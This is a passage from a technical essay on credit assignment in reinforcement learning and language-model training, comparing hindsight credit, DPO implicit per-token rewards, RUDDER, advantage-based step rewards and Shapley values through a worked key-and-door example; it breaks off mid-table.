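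*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the question of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and everything else had stayed the same. Suppose the door sticks half the time and gives a reward of 20 if it opens, and the comparison policy tries it half the time. If the door was going to open, trying it gives 20 while the policy averages 10, so the credit for trying it is 10. If the door was going to stick, both actions give 0, so the credit is 0. The average credit is 5, which is the advantage of trying the door. Shaping changes none of these numbers.

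The 5 is the right number for judging the agent's decision, since the agent couldn't know whether the door would stick, but someone explaining why this run succeeded has a reason to prefer the 10.

Li and colleagues built a small test that combines the two concerns. The first action selects either a skill branch or a luck branch. The reward is 1 or 0, determined by the last action in the skill branch and by a coin flip in the luck branch. They argue that the last action deserves no credit on a lucky run, and that the first action deserves more credit on a successful skill run than on a lucky one. The advantage meets only the first requirement. Under a random policy, both branches have an expected reward of 0.5, so the first action's advantage is 0 whichever branch it selects. Of the methods they tested, only their own met both requirements. But they set the requirements themselves, and it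 isn't clear that choosing between two branches of equal value should earn any credit.

Another measure in the survey, the distributional advantage, could distinguish the two branches in other cases. It measures how much an action changes the probability distribution of the return, so an action that changes only the risk can get credit. Against the coin-flipping policy, the successful key-and-door run gets (0.21, 0, 1) bits. Ignoring the key gets 0.42 bits, more than taking it, because it makes failure certain. The distributional advantage therefore measures how much an action influences the return, but not whether that influence is good. Pignatelli and colleagues note that it has only been studied in theory.

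### Credit in hindsight

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) measures how relevant an earlier action was to an outcome. It divides the probability that the agent took the action, given the outcome, by the probability that the policy takes it. The coin-flipping policy takes the key half the time, but every run that reaches the door with the key includes taking it, so the ratio for taking the key is 1/0.5 = 2. For walking the corridor, where the agent has no choice, the ratio is 1.

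An action gets credit for each later reward, weighted by the ratio minus 1. On the successful run, taking the key therefore gets (2 − 1) × 10 = 10. (Immediate reward is credited separately, as its difference from the policy's average reward in that state, so opening the door gets 10 − 5 = 5.) The key's credit of 10 is larger than its advantage of 2.5 because it comes from a successful run. Only a quarter of the policy's runs succeed, so the average credit over all runs is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5.

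A second version uses the remaining return instead of later states. It multiplies this return by 1 minus the inverse of the corresponding ratio, which gives (1 − 0.5) × 10 = 5 for both taking the key and opening the door.

The table compares these measures on the successful run under two shaped versions of the reward, with the coin-flipping policy throughout.

| Measure | Rewards (0, 0, 10) | Rewards (10, 0, 0) |
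|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 2.5, 0, 5 | 2.5, 0, 5 |
| Best minus worst action value | 5, 0, 10 | 5, 0, 10 |
| Distributional advantage, in bits | 0.21, 0, 1 | 0.21, 0, 1 |
| Hindsight from later states | 10, 0, 5 | 5, 0, 5 |
| Hindsight from the return | 5, 0, 5 | 5, 0, 0 |

Shaping doesn't change the hindsight ratios on this run, but it changes the rewards and returns that go with them. When the ratios come from later states, these changes cancel on average. Under the rewards (10, 0, 0), taking the key gets 5 on the successful run and −5 if the agent then walks away. The runs without the key get 5, and the average including them is still 2.5.

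When the ratios come from the return, the changes may not cancel. The formula assumes that every return the policy can get from a state can also follow the action being credited. Opening the door breaks this assumption because it can't produce the return for walking away. The credit for opening the door is still correct while that return is 0, but shaping changes that return to −10, and opening the door then gets 0 instead of its true advantage of 5.

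Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on three small tasks. In a chain with a shortcut to the goal, the version based on later states learned to use the shortcut faster than a standard method and estimated the shortcut's advantage more accurately when the policy rarely took it. When the relevant state was hidden, this version lost its benefit, while the one based on the return still helped. Schubert later found that learned hindsight probabilities have difficulty tracking a policy that is still changing. With exact probabilities, the method beat the standard one on every task. These experiments mainly test learning speed, although comparing the estimated advantage with the true one also checks the credit itself.

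Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, found that using later states as hindsight can credit an action for a reward it did not affect. Suppose every agent collects an apple worth 1 in the corridor. The state there includes whether the agent has the key, so the ratio for taking the key is again 2, and taking the key gets a credit of 1 for the apple. These errors cancel on average across runs, but the credit is still wrong for this run.

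Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by asking whether the agent would still have got the same reward after another action. Their contribution coefficient is the same ratio minus 1, but it uses the size of the reward instead of the state. The key's coefficient is 0 for an apple reward, which is equally likely with and without the key, and 1 for the reward of 10. In their key-to-door task, with the key and door 100 apart, exact coefficients let the agent solve the task almost immediately. Exact hindsight from states did barely better than REINFORCE, a basic training method that credits each action with the whole return that follows. But when they gave an apple the same reward as the treasure behind the door, the coefficients no longer distinguished the two, and performance fell. A variant that uses learned features of the rewarding object did not have this problem.

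Shaping can cause the same confusion. Under the rewards (10, 0, 0), opening the door earns 0, like walking the corridor, so we can no longer identify success by the size of the reward. Under (−20, 30, 0), the largest later reward to which taking the key contributes is the 30 in the corridor. We can avoid this by measuring the contribution to an event, such as the door opening, instead of to a reward. The coefficient of taking the key for that event is 1 in every shaped version, because the calculation doesn't use the rewards. However, we have to decide which event counts as success, and we can't determine that from a plot of the learned reward.

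## What do the per-token rewards of language models measure?

Researchers can compute a reward for each token in a language model's answer and colour the text by reward, so that some words seem to be the ones that made the answer good or bad. To interpret these rewards, we can treat writing as a decision process, like the key-and-door task. As in the earlier mathematics examples, each action adds a token. The state is the prefix, which is all the text so far, including the prompt. The episode ends when the model writes a special end-of-text token. Language-model training rarely uses a discount, so γ is 1 in this section.

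Since the state contains everything written so far, only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. The states therefore form a tree that starts at the prompt and whose branches never rejoin. The key-and-door example is also a tree if each of its four runs has its own ending.

### Every split of the same total differs by shaping

Suppose two reward functions each give every token a number that depends only on the prefix and the token. If their totals agree on every complete response, the two functions differ by potential-based shaping. This is a special case of the earlier result by Skalse and colleagues about runs with equal returns, but the proof is shorter in a tree.

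Write d(s, a) for the second reward minus the first, and let Φ(s) be the sum of d over all the tokens between the prompt and the prefix s. Only one path leads to s, so Φ(s) is a single well-defined number. Adding the token a adds d(s, a) to the running sum, which means that

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = d(s, a)

where s′ is the prefix after the token. This is the shaping formula with γ = 1. Φ is zero at the prompt, where the sum has no terms yet, and zero at the end of every complete response, where the two totals agree.

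For example, the key-and-door versions (0, 0, 10) and (−20, 30, 0) differ by −20, 30 and −10 on the successful run. The running sums of these differences are −20, 10 and 0, the potentials used earlier to produce the second version.

For any one response, someone can therefore choose the rewards of all tokens but the last freely, and let the last token make up the total. The only restriction is that two responses with the same beginning must have the same numbers until they diverge. (Some methods read a finished response and split its score among the tokens. Their numbers can depend on later text, and the proof doesn't cover them.)

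Comparisons between responses to the same prompt also leave one constant per prompt undetermined, as they do for each starting state in other tasks. If the running sum ends at c for every response to a prompt, subtracting c from the potential everywhere makes it zero at the end and −c at the prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, treat the whole response as one action, so this constant is the only shaping left in their setting. They note that collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it.

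### The implicit reward

Most methods for training language models on preferences include a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model as it was before this training. For each token, the net reward is r(s, a) − β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the token. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. In the classical version, a separate reward model scores the finished response, and the last token receives the whole score.

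Direct preference optimization (DPO, 2023) does not use a separate reward model. It applies the usual logistic formula for comparisons to the language model, replacing each step's reward with β log(π/π_ref), called the token's implicit reward. The original derivation treated a whole response as a single action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives what this quantity means for a single token.

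Let V(s) now be the penalised optimal value, which is the highest expected reward, after subtracting penalties, that any model could get from the prefix s onwards. It is zero once the response is complete. At s, the best model chooses its probabilities to maximise

Σ π(a|s) [r(s, a) + V(s′) − β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))]

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The solution starts from the reference model's probabilities and raises them for tokens that lead to more value:

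π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp([r(s, a) + V(s′)] / β) / Z(s)

Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, rewrite the sum above as β log Z(s) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π*. This divergence measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero only when they match. The maximum is therefore at π = π*, and V(s) = β log Z(s). Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

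β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

So the implicit reward is the original reward r plus potential-based shaping, with V as the potential. Over a whole response, all the values except V(prompt) cancel, and the implicit rewards add up to the total of r, minus V(prompt). Both responses in a comparison share the prompt, so V(prompt) cancels too, and the implicit reward predicts the same preferences as r.

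The right-hand side is also an advantage, since r(s, a) + V(s′) is an action value and V(s) is the value of the state. Like the ordinary advantages in earlier sections, this advantage is the same for every shaped version of r, because shaping doesn't change the best model π*. But it depends on the reference model and β, much as an ordinary advantage depends on the comparison policy.

### Many Q-functions for one model

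Rafailov and colleagues also prove that reward functions and optimal action-value functions (Q-functions) correspond one to one in the token process. If two reward functions differ, they differ at some token after which they agree on every continuation. The value V of the next prefix is then the same under both, so the action values at that token must differ. Conversely, V can be calculated from Q, and the reward for adding token a to prefix s is Q(s, a) − V(s′), where s′ is the resulting prefix.

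Preferences don't identify a unique reward because they don't identify a unique Q-function. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible token and converts these scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit at a prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the Q-function that the logits represent, and therefore the reward. For instance, at the door with the key, opening and walking away have action values of 10 and 0 under the rewards (0, 0, 10), and 0 and −10 under (10, 0, 0). The gap is 10 in both cases, so the trained model is the same. Rafailov and colleagues point out this free parameter and treat all such rewards as equivalent.

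The log-ratio avoids the non-uniqueness problem because next-token probabilities add up to 1. At every prefix, the average of exp(implicit reward / β) over tokens drawn from the reference model is the sum of π_ref × π/π_ref, which is 1. Only one member of each family of shaped rewards can satisfy this condition at every prefix. The shaping potential must be zero at the end of the response. If it is zero after every possible next token, it must also be zero at the current prefix, or the average would not be 1. Repeating this step backwards from the end shows that the potential is zero at every prefix.

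### The key-and-door example with a reference model

If all the reward comes at the end, V has a simple form. Before the last token r is 0, so exp(V(s)/β) is just the reference model's average of exp(V(s′)/β) over the next token. Repeating this step until the end gives

V(s) = β log E[exp(return / β)]

where the average is over the reference model's continuations from s. High returns count for more here than in an ordinary average, especially when β is small.

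Suppose the reference model picks either option with equal probability at both choices, and β is 10/ln 5, or about 6.21. Then exp(return / β) is 5 for success and 1 for failure. Its average is (5 + 1)/2 = 3 at the door with the key, and also 3 in the corridor with the key. Without the key it is 1, so at the start it is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The implicit rewards on the successful run are

- taking the key: β ln(3/2) ≈ 2.52
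- walking the corridor: β ln(3/3) = 0
- opening the door: β ln(5/3) ≈ 3.17

The trained model takes the key 75% of the time and, if it has the key, opens the door 83% of the time. The rewards total 5.69, which is the return of 10 minus the starting state's value of 4.31. The next table shows how the implicit rewards change when only β varies. The last two columns give the rewards for the two wrong choices.

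| β | Take the key | Walk the corridor | Open the door | Ignore the key | Walk away with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | −8.61 | −9.31 |
| 6.21 | 2.52 | 0 | 3.17 | −4.31 | −6.83 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 0 | 4.88 | −2.60 | −5.12 |
| Very large | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | −2.5 | −5 |

When β is very large, V approaches the reference model's ordinary average return, so the implicit rewards approach the reference model's advantages. When β is close to 0, V approaches the best achievable return, so the implicit rewards approach the optimal advantages, which are 0 for every right choice. Every row has the same return and reference model, and would have the same preferences.

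In practice β is often small. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026), a variant of DPO that weights tokens unequally, uses 0.01 or 0.1. If people prefer one response 88% of the time, the logistic formula puts its total reward 2 higher, which is 200β when β is 0.01 and 20β when β is 0.1. In the key-and-door example, success is worth only 1.6β more than failure at the middle setting. A model that fitted such preferences exactly would be near the top of the table, but *Se-DPO* trains for one pass through the data, which may stop well short of an exact fit.

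Near the top of the table, the rewards for right choices mostly reflect how unlikely those choices were under the reference model. The trained model picks the best token almost every time, so the token's implicit reward is about −β log π_ref. At β = 1, both right choices get 0.69 because the reference model gave each a 50% chance. If the reference model had taken the key 90% of the time, taking it would get only 0.11, even though the run would still fail without the key.

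A similar limit holds for every β. No probability can exceed 1, so a token's implicit reward can't exceed −β log π_ref. If the reference model would have written a token 99% of the time, that token's reward can be at most about 0.01β, even if any other token would have ruined the answer. A reward near zero may therefore mean either that the token was unimportant or that the reference model was already likely to write it.

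Rafailov and colleagues show that the implicit reward is never positive on average over the tokens the reference model would write. In the example, the average for the first choice is (2.52 − 4.31)/2, or about −0.9, so a token with a slightly negative reward has not necessarily made the response worse. They use the same result to explain why the implicit reward of even preferred responses often falls during DPO training if the reference model was first trained to imitate those responses.

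### What a limited set of comparisons leaves open

For a given reference model and β, unlimited comparisons between responses would determine every implicit reward. They would reveal the differences in total reward between all responses to a prompt, and those differences determine how likely the best model is to write each response, and hence each token. But real datasets often contain only one pair of responses per prompt.

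Suppose the only comparisons are between the successful run and a run that ignores the key and then walks away from the door, and they show a gap of 10. The model above fits these comparisons, but so does a model that takes the key five times out of six and then, like the reference model, opens the door only half the time. Its implicit rewards on the successful run are (3.17, 0, 0), and ignoring the key gets −6.83, so the gap is again 10, but all the credit has moved to taking the key. A comparison between opening the door and walking away from it with the key would rule this model out. The equivalent for text is to compare responses that share a long beginning, but two separately written responses usually diverge within a few words.

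*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes token credit as "weakly identified" because training constrains the sum of the log-ratios over a whole response, but people read the individual terms as credit. How the model splits that sum among tokens depends on the network and the training procedure, so we need experiments to tell whether the individual values are good measures of credit.

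### Coloured examples

The best-known evidence for reading implicit rewards as credit comes from Rafailov and colleagues. They used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had been offered a salary of $38,000 and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management job, and coloured each token in both versions by its implicit reward. The false details stood out, while the other tokens kept similar colours, even those between the two errors. Two more edited summaries, with a false "busted knee" and a false "iPhone", gave similar results.

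This comparison is sound at the first altered token. Both versions have the same prefix there, so V(s) is the same, and the difference between the two implicit rewards is the difference between two action values. After that token the prefixes differ, so the values may differ too. The larger problem is that the researchers used only three hand-edited examples and reported no count of how often harmless tokens stand out or errors don't. Some of the errors are also easy to spot. For example, an offer of $250,000 directly contradicts the post. Rafailov and colleagues call their observations qualitative and say that they warrant a larger study.

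DPO does worse in other coloured examples. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows two answers to a question about sorting five numbers. DPO gave nearly the same reward to most tokens. It gave lower rewards to a few wrong ones, such as "13", but missed others. Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), presents the same method and repeats the finding.

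In an example from *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DPO gave high rewards to line breaks in both the preferred and the rejected answer to a school maths problem, but not to important numbers such as "$7" and "$133". The paper attributes this to the log-ratio, because a model that isn't fully trained can assign high probability to a wrong token, and the reference model adds noise that can produce outliers.

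The first of these criticisms is only partly right, because the log-ratio doesn't reward confidence alone. If the reference model was equally confident about a wrong token, that token's implicit reward is zero. The upper limit from the key-and-door example may also explain the overlooked numbers, at least the correct ones, since the reference model may have been almost certain to write them. The reward on line breaks is harder to justify. But if line breaks occur equally often in both answers, extra reward on them largely cancels in the comparison, so the training data does little to correct it.

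Chen and colleagues instead train a separate scoring model so that the average of its token scores predicts which response people prefer. Shaping with a potential of zero at the prompt leaves all these averages unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine the new token scores either. The new scores may still be better in practice, but one pair of coloured answers is weak evidence for that, or against DPO.

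### Locating errors

Gao and colleagues provide a more systematic test. They used ProcessBench, a benchmark that asks where the reasoning in a mathematical solution goes wrong, and compared four ways of training a reward model:

- DPO;
- a log-ratio trained on whether each final answer was right or wrong;
- Chen and colleagues' separate scoring model;
- their own method, which trains the running total of the log-ratios at every prefix to predict whether the solution will succeed.

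The table gives F1 scores averaged over four sets of problems, where higher is better.

| Starting model | DPO | Right or wrong answers | Separate scoring model | Prefix values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 27.8 | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 27.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 31.9 | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

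The ability to rank whole solutions is a poor guide to these differences. When the reward models based on the larger Qwen model had to pick the best of several solutions, DPO and the log-ratio trained on final answers both scored 46.7, and the prefix values scored 46.8. We would expect such similar scores if training fixes the total rewards but only loosely constrains how they are divided among the tokens. But the ProcessBench solutions also have a different format from the training solutions, and Gao and colleagues treat the benchmark partly as a test of whether the models can handle that, so the low ProcessBench scores could come from either cause. DPO also does much better with the largest model, where the gap is only about three points.

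They also compared two ways of scoring a step with the log-ratio. An earlier method sums the log-ratios from the beginning of the solution to the end of the step. Summing only those within the step gave higher scores for every implicit reward model. The derivation explains why. If all the reward comes at the end, the running total is V(s) − V(prompt), which measures how well the solution is going so far, while the sum within a step is the change in V that the step produced. After an early mistake, the running total can stay low through many correct steps.

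Part of the trouble may be that implicit rewards are sensitive to wording. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared them with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of a response. They trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same preferences. Implicit reward models were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, though they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The paper's theory suggests that wording matters because training that raises the implicit reward of one response may not raise, and can even lower, the reward of another that makes the same point in different words.

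Razin and colleagues measured accuracy on whole responses, so their results don't directly show which tokens get the wrong reward. But if the total reward depends on wording, at least some of the per-token rewards must too, so a highlighted token may reflect a preferred phrase more than a preferred idea.

### Credit that shifts during training

Zhao and colleagues accept that the token-level implicit reward isn't unique under shaping. They defend the log-ratio as a convention that always gives the same numbers for a given trained model and reference model. They are right, and this reproducibility is an advantage over an arbitrary potential. But reproducibility doesn't make the numbers a measure of credit, because a rule that always put the whole reward on the last token would be just as reproducible.

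The trained model also changes throughout training. Zhao and colleagues followed 200 examples through 15 saved copies of a model during ordinary DPO training and ranked the tokens by the size of their implicit reward, regardless of sign. Only 56% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still there late in training, while two random selections would overlap by 20%. Their own method calculates each token's credit from the size of its implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that point. In a separate run with this method, the first and last top fifths overlapped by 33.6%.

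Zhao and colleagues infer from this that credit should be recalculated as training proceeds, and that the odd highlights in earlier work, such as those on line breaks, came from an early stage of training. The ranking's correlation with the final ranking does rise from 0.493 to 1, but it has to end at 1 because the last copy of the model is compared with itself, and the copies just before it are nearly the same model. The rise shows that the credit converged, but it would look much the same if the credit had converged on the wrong tokens. They also cite better benchmark results, but a reward can help training without measuring credit correctly.

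Zhao and colleagues found that the implicit reward varied more between the later copies where the reference model was more uncertain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86. This supports Chen and colleagues' complaint about noise. The two papers partly disagree about line breaks. Zhao and colleagues report that line breaks in poems can get high credit, and consider this appropriate because they carry the structure of a poem.

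### Rewards recovered from demonstrations

Language models also learn from demonstrations, usually by raising the probability of each token in expert-written responses. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that this imitation training is a special case of inferring a reward from expert behaviour. The log-probability of a token under the trained model then equals r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), where the value function V does not involve a reference model. The demonstrations therefore determine the reward only up to shaping, as with the noisily rational demonstrators in an earlier section.

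Log-probabilities are never positive, so summing them favours short responses. To correct for this, Li and colleagues subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through training. The difference is an implicit reward with β = 1 and the halfway copy as the reference model, so it measures what the second half of training changed.

In the key-and-door example, suppose imitation training raises how often the model takes the key from 50% to 75%, and how often it opens the door from 50% to 83%. If the model learned about the key in the first half of training and about the door in the second, the successful run gets rewards of (0, 0, 0.51). If it learned them in the opposite order, the run gets (0.41, 0, 0), even though the final model and the task are the same.

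Li and colleagues illustrate their reward with a problem about a worker who works 45 hours, earning $10 an hour for the first 40 and 1.2 times as much for overtime. They changed the overtime rate in a correct solution from 1.2 to 2.2, and the first digit of the wrong rate got a low reward. The "5" for the overtime hours got a fairly high reward, which they see as credit for a valid step, because the solution had skipped the subtraction of 40 from 45. Another possible explanation is that the halfway copy's prediction of that number was less certain. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the log-ratio, since it measures only how much more likely the "5" became in the second half of the training.

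## How do researchers pick one version, and what does the choice assume?

Researchers who need a reward for every step have to choose one way to split the total. Some choose the split that should be easiest to learn from, and others choose the one that is easiest to inspect. Each choice adds an assumption that doesn't come from the training data, so the same successful key-and-door run gets different per-step rewards under different splits.

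### Leaving no reward to wait for

Delayed rewards are hard to learn from because the agent has to average over everything that might happen between an action and its result. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) therefore moves reward between steps so that the expected sum of all later rewards is zero after any action. The agent can then judge an action by its average immediate reward alone.

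For tasks with a single reward at the end, they prove that this requirement fixes the expected reward of every step once someone has chosen a policy:

reward for step t = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The rewards up to step t must add up to Q(sₜ, aₜ), so the first step gets Q(s₀, a₀). For the coin-flipping policy, the action values on the successful run are 5, 5 and 10, which gives rewards of (5, 0, 5). If the agent walks away from the door instead, the rewards are (5, 0, −5), so the reward at the door averages zero, as required.

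These numbers are close to the advantages, (2.5, 0, 5). When nothing is random and all the reward comes at the end, an action's value equals the value of the state it leads to. The formula therefore gives each action its advantage, except that the first action also gets the 2.5 the agent could expect before acting.

Like the advantages, these rewards depend on the policy. If the agent opens the door with probability q, the successful run gets rewards (10q, 0, 10(1 − q)), so the peak in the plot moves from the last step to the first as the agent opens the door more reliably.

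Chance complicates this further. Suppose the agent has to look for the key in one of two boxes. The left box contains it 80% of the time and the right box 20%. If the key is worth 5, opening the left box has an action value of 4 and opening the right box has an action value of 1. An agent that finds the key then gets 5 − 4 = 1 for walking down the corridor if it chose the left box, and 5 − 1 = 4 if it chose the right. This reward reflects luck in the previous step, but a plot would show it one step late, in the corridor. It also depends on which box the agent opened, which isn't part of the state "in the corridor with the key". Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward function can't in general make all expected future reward zero, and they let the reward depend on two successive states and actions instead. Shaping with a potential on states is a special case of their redistributions,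 but it can't in general produce the one they want.

In practice the action values are unknown, so RUDDER trains a recurrent network to predict an episode's return after every step and uses the change in the prediction as the reward. When the agent reaches the door, however, the state already shows whether it has the key, so the network could predict the return from the last step alone, and taking the key would earn no reward. RUDDER calls this "explaining away" and counters it by giving the network the differences between successive steps, so that the key shows up only when the agent takes it.

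If the last prediction is wrong, an extra reward at the end corrects the total. This preserves the best policy but does not correct a false reward in the middle. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that redistribution may introduce spurious rewards. They also show a run of the Atari game Bowling in which the reward moves from the end of the episode to the actions that steer the ball into the pins. That assignment of credit is sensible, but it is one example from a game in which the important actions are obvious.

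*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) imposes a weaker requirement. Its method cuts each run in two at a random point and trains a network to score both parts so that the scores add up to the return. A step's reward is the increase in the first part's score when that step is added, averaged over the histories that lead to the same state. In the key-and-door example, any split of the return across the three steps meets this requirement. The network can score the run up to the corridor as x and the run up to the door as y, for any x and y, as long as it lowers the scores of the remaining parts to match. The successful run then gets rewards of (x, y − x, 10 − y), which cover the whole family of shaped versions with zero potential at the start. Which version the method produces depends on the network's design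 and training.

### Advantages as rewards

A designer can also use the advantages themselves as rewards, without adding a start value to the first step. Since A(s, a) is the average of R + γV(s′) − V(s) over the next state, this is equivalent to shaping the reward with V as the potential and then replacing each action's shaped reward with its average over the possible next states. The averaging step is a case of S′-redistribution.

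The best policy should therefore remain the best, whichever comparison policy supplies the advantages. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove this and bound how much worse the result can be when the advantages are only estimates. They use a known identity, in which the expected total advantage an agent collects equals the expected return of the policy it follows minus that of the comparison policy. The comparison policy's expected return is constant, so maximising the expected total advantage also maximises the expected return.

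They also prove that action values don't have this property, although people often use them as rewards for steps of reasoning. A change to the key-and-door example shows why. Suppose that ignoring the key now leads to a certain reward of 8 at the third step. The best behaviour is still to take the key and open the door, for 10. For the coin-flipping policy, the rewards are:

| Reward used | Take key, walk, open door | Ignore key, then collect 8 |
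|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 + 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Action values | 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 |
| Advantages | −1.5 + 0 + 5 = 3.5 | 1.5 + 0 + 0 = 1.5 |

Action values count the same expected future reward again at every step, so they favour the route that looks good early. The advantages keep the correct gap of 2, but they give −1.5 for taking the key, which is the best first move. The value is negative because an agent that flips a coin at the door would do better with the certain 8. Someone who read it as credit would therefore mistake the right move for a wrong one.

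Another theorem by Jia and colleagues covers per-step rewards fitted to data that record only each run's total. It limits the error in expected returns, but not in the rewards for single steps. If the data cover the relevant states and actions, the fitted rewards give nearly the right expected return for every policy, and labels for individual steps reduce the amount of data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the length of the run. The proof shows that at any state that appears often in the data, the error accumulated on the way there is nearly the same on every path. An accumulated error that depends only on the state is a potential, so the errors the theorem allows in single steps are roughly shaping terms.

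### Choosing the comparison policy for its usefulness

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) use advantages to reward the steps of a language model's mathematical reasoning. They argue that a step's reward should measure progress, which is the change in the probability of reaching a correct answer. They compute this change under a separate policy, which they call the prover, and add it to the usual reward for a correct final answer.

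Setlur and colleagues give three arguments for using a separate prover. Ordinary training already uses the trained model's own advantages, so adding them again changes only the size of the update. A weak prover fails from almost any state, while a very strong one succeeds from almost any state, even after a useless step, so the advantages are close to zero in both cases. They also found that training on a strong prover's action values produced models that only rephrased the question.

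Their main family of provers samples K solutions and keeps the best. If the original model succeeds from some point with probability Q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. Consider a step that raises Q from 0.1 to 0.2:

| K | Before the step | After the step | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.966 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

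The reward for the same step in the same solution changes more than sevenfold. In search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, K = 4 worked best. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a weaker 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than using the 27-billion model itself as the prover. The theoretical explanation is that a good prover distinguishes strongly between the steps that the trained model takes, without ranking them too differently from how that model would.

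This is a reasonable way to choose a training signal. The authors reject the common view that step rewards should mainly judge whether a step is mathematically correct, because a model may need trivial or repetitive steps to find an answer. A low reward therefore doesn't mean the step was wrong. To interpret the reward, a reader has to know which prover was used, and the authors chose that prover because it helped training.

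### Equal shares and Shapley values

The simplest rule gives every step the same share. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier method, IRCR, that does this. On the successful run, it gives each step 3.33, including the steps spent walking down the corridor. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, is similar. It compares a response's score with the average for the same prompt and applies the result equally to every token (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*). Minsky's example, in which each of a million decisions gets a millionth of the credit, follows the same rule. Equal shares aren't meant to show which steps mattered, so they are unlikely to mislead anyone.

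The Shapley value makes the attempt. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where players earn something together and have to divide it. Let v(S) be what a group S of players would earn without the others. Player i's share is the average amount by which i raises the earnings when the players join one at a time, over all N! orders of joining:

share of i = Σ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

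The sum runs over all groups S that don't include i. This is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- *Efficiency.* The shares add up to what all the players earn together.
- *Symmetry.* Two players who always contribute the same amount get the same share.
- *Null player.* A player who never contributes anything gets nothing.
- *Linearity.* If two games are added together, so are the shares.

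In the key-and-door example, either decision alone earns 0 and both together earn 10. Whichever decision is added second contributes the whole 10, so each gets 5 when averaged over the two orders. This matches the view that necessary actions deserve equal credit.

The conditions settle how to divide the earnings once v is known, but they don't say what v should be. An action can't simply be missing from a run, so someone has to decide what happens in its place:

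| When an action is absent | Take the key | Walk the corridor | Open the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes the wrong choice | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The agent flips a coin | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 |
| The agent ignores the key but still opens the door | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent gets no further | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Every row satisfies the four conditions. In the coin-flip row the shares add up to 7.5 because the game is already worth 2.5 with no players. The last row matches equal splitting because nobody reaches the door without walking down the corridor. So the Shapley value depends on a baseline just as the advantage does, which can be easy to miss when it is described as "fair division".

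### Shapley values for text

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value to language models. The players are pieces of a response, and v is the reward model's score for the text with blanks in place of the absent pieces. The researchers write that, ideally, they would have the model rewrite the missing pieces many times and average the scores, but they use blanks as a practical approximation. Text with blanks is unlike the text reward models are trained on, so part of a piece's credit may only reflect the reward model's poor handling of blanks.

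The choice of pieces also affects the result. With N pieces there are 2ᴺ groups to score, about a billion for 30 pieces. Cao and colleagues therefore use single tokens only for very short responses, and phrases or sentences for longer ones. They also use an approximation, the Owen value, which treats related pieces as blocks. Each piece's credit goes to its last token. If the key-and-door run were split into two pieces, the first containing the key and corridor steps and the second the door step, giving each piece's credit to its last step would produce (0, 5, 5). The corridor step would then get all the credit for taking the key.

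Another problem is that human comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward model's scores, yet Cao and colleagues set the value of an empty response to 0. Suppose another reward model gives every non-empty text 6 more points. The first piece added then contributes an extra 6, and each of the N pieces is equally likely to be first, so each piece's credit rises by 6/N. In a response of three sentences, a sentence with a credit of −1 would move to +1. The sentences' ranking by credit stays the same, but the signs depend on the choice of zero point.

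### Splits that depend on how the run ends

On the successful run, *RUDDER* and the Shapley value both give (5, 0, 5). They are still different rules, as the failing run shows.

| Rule | Take key, walk, open door | Take key, walk, walk away |
|---|---|---|
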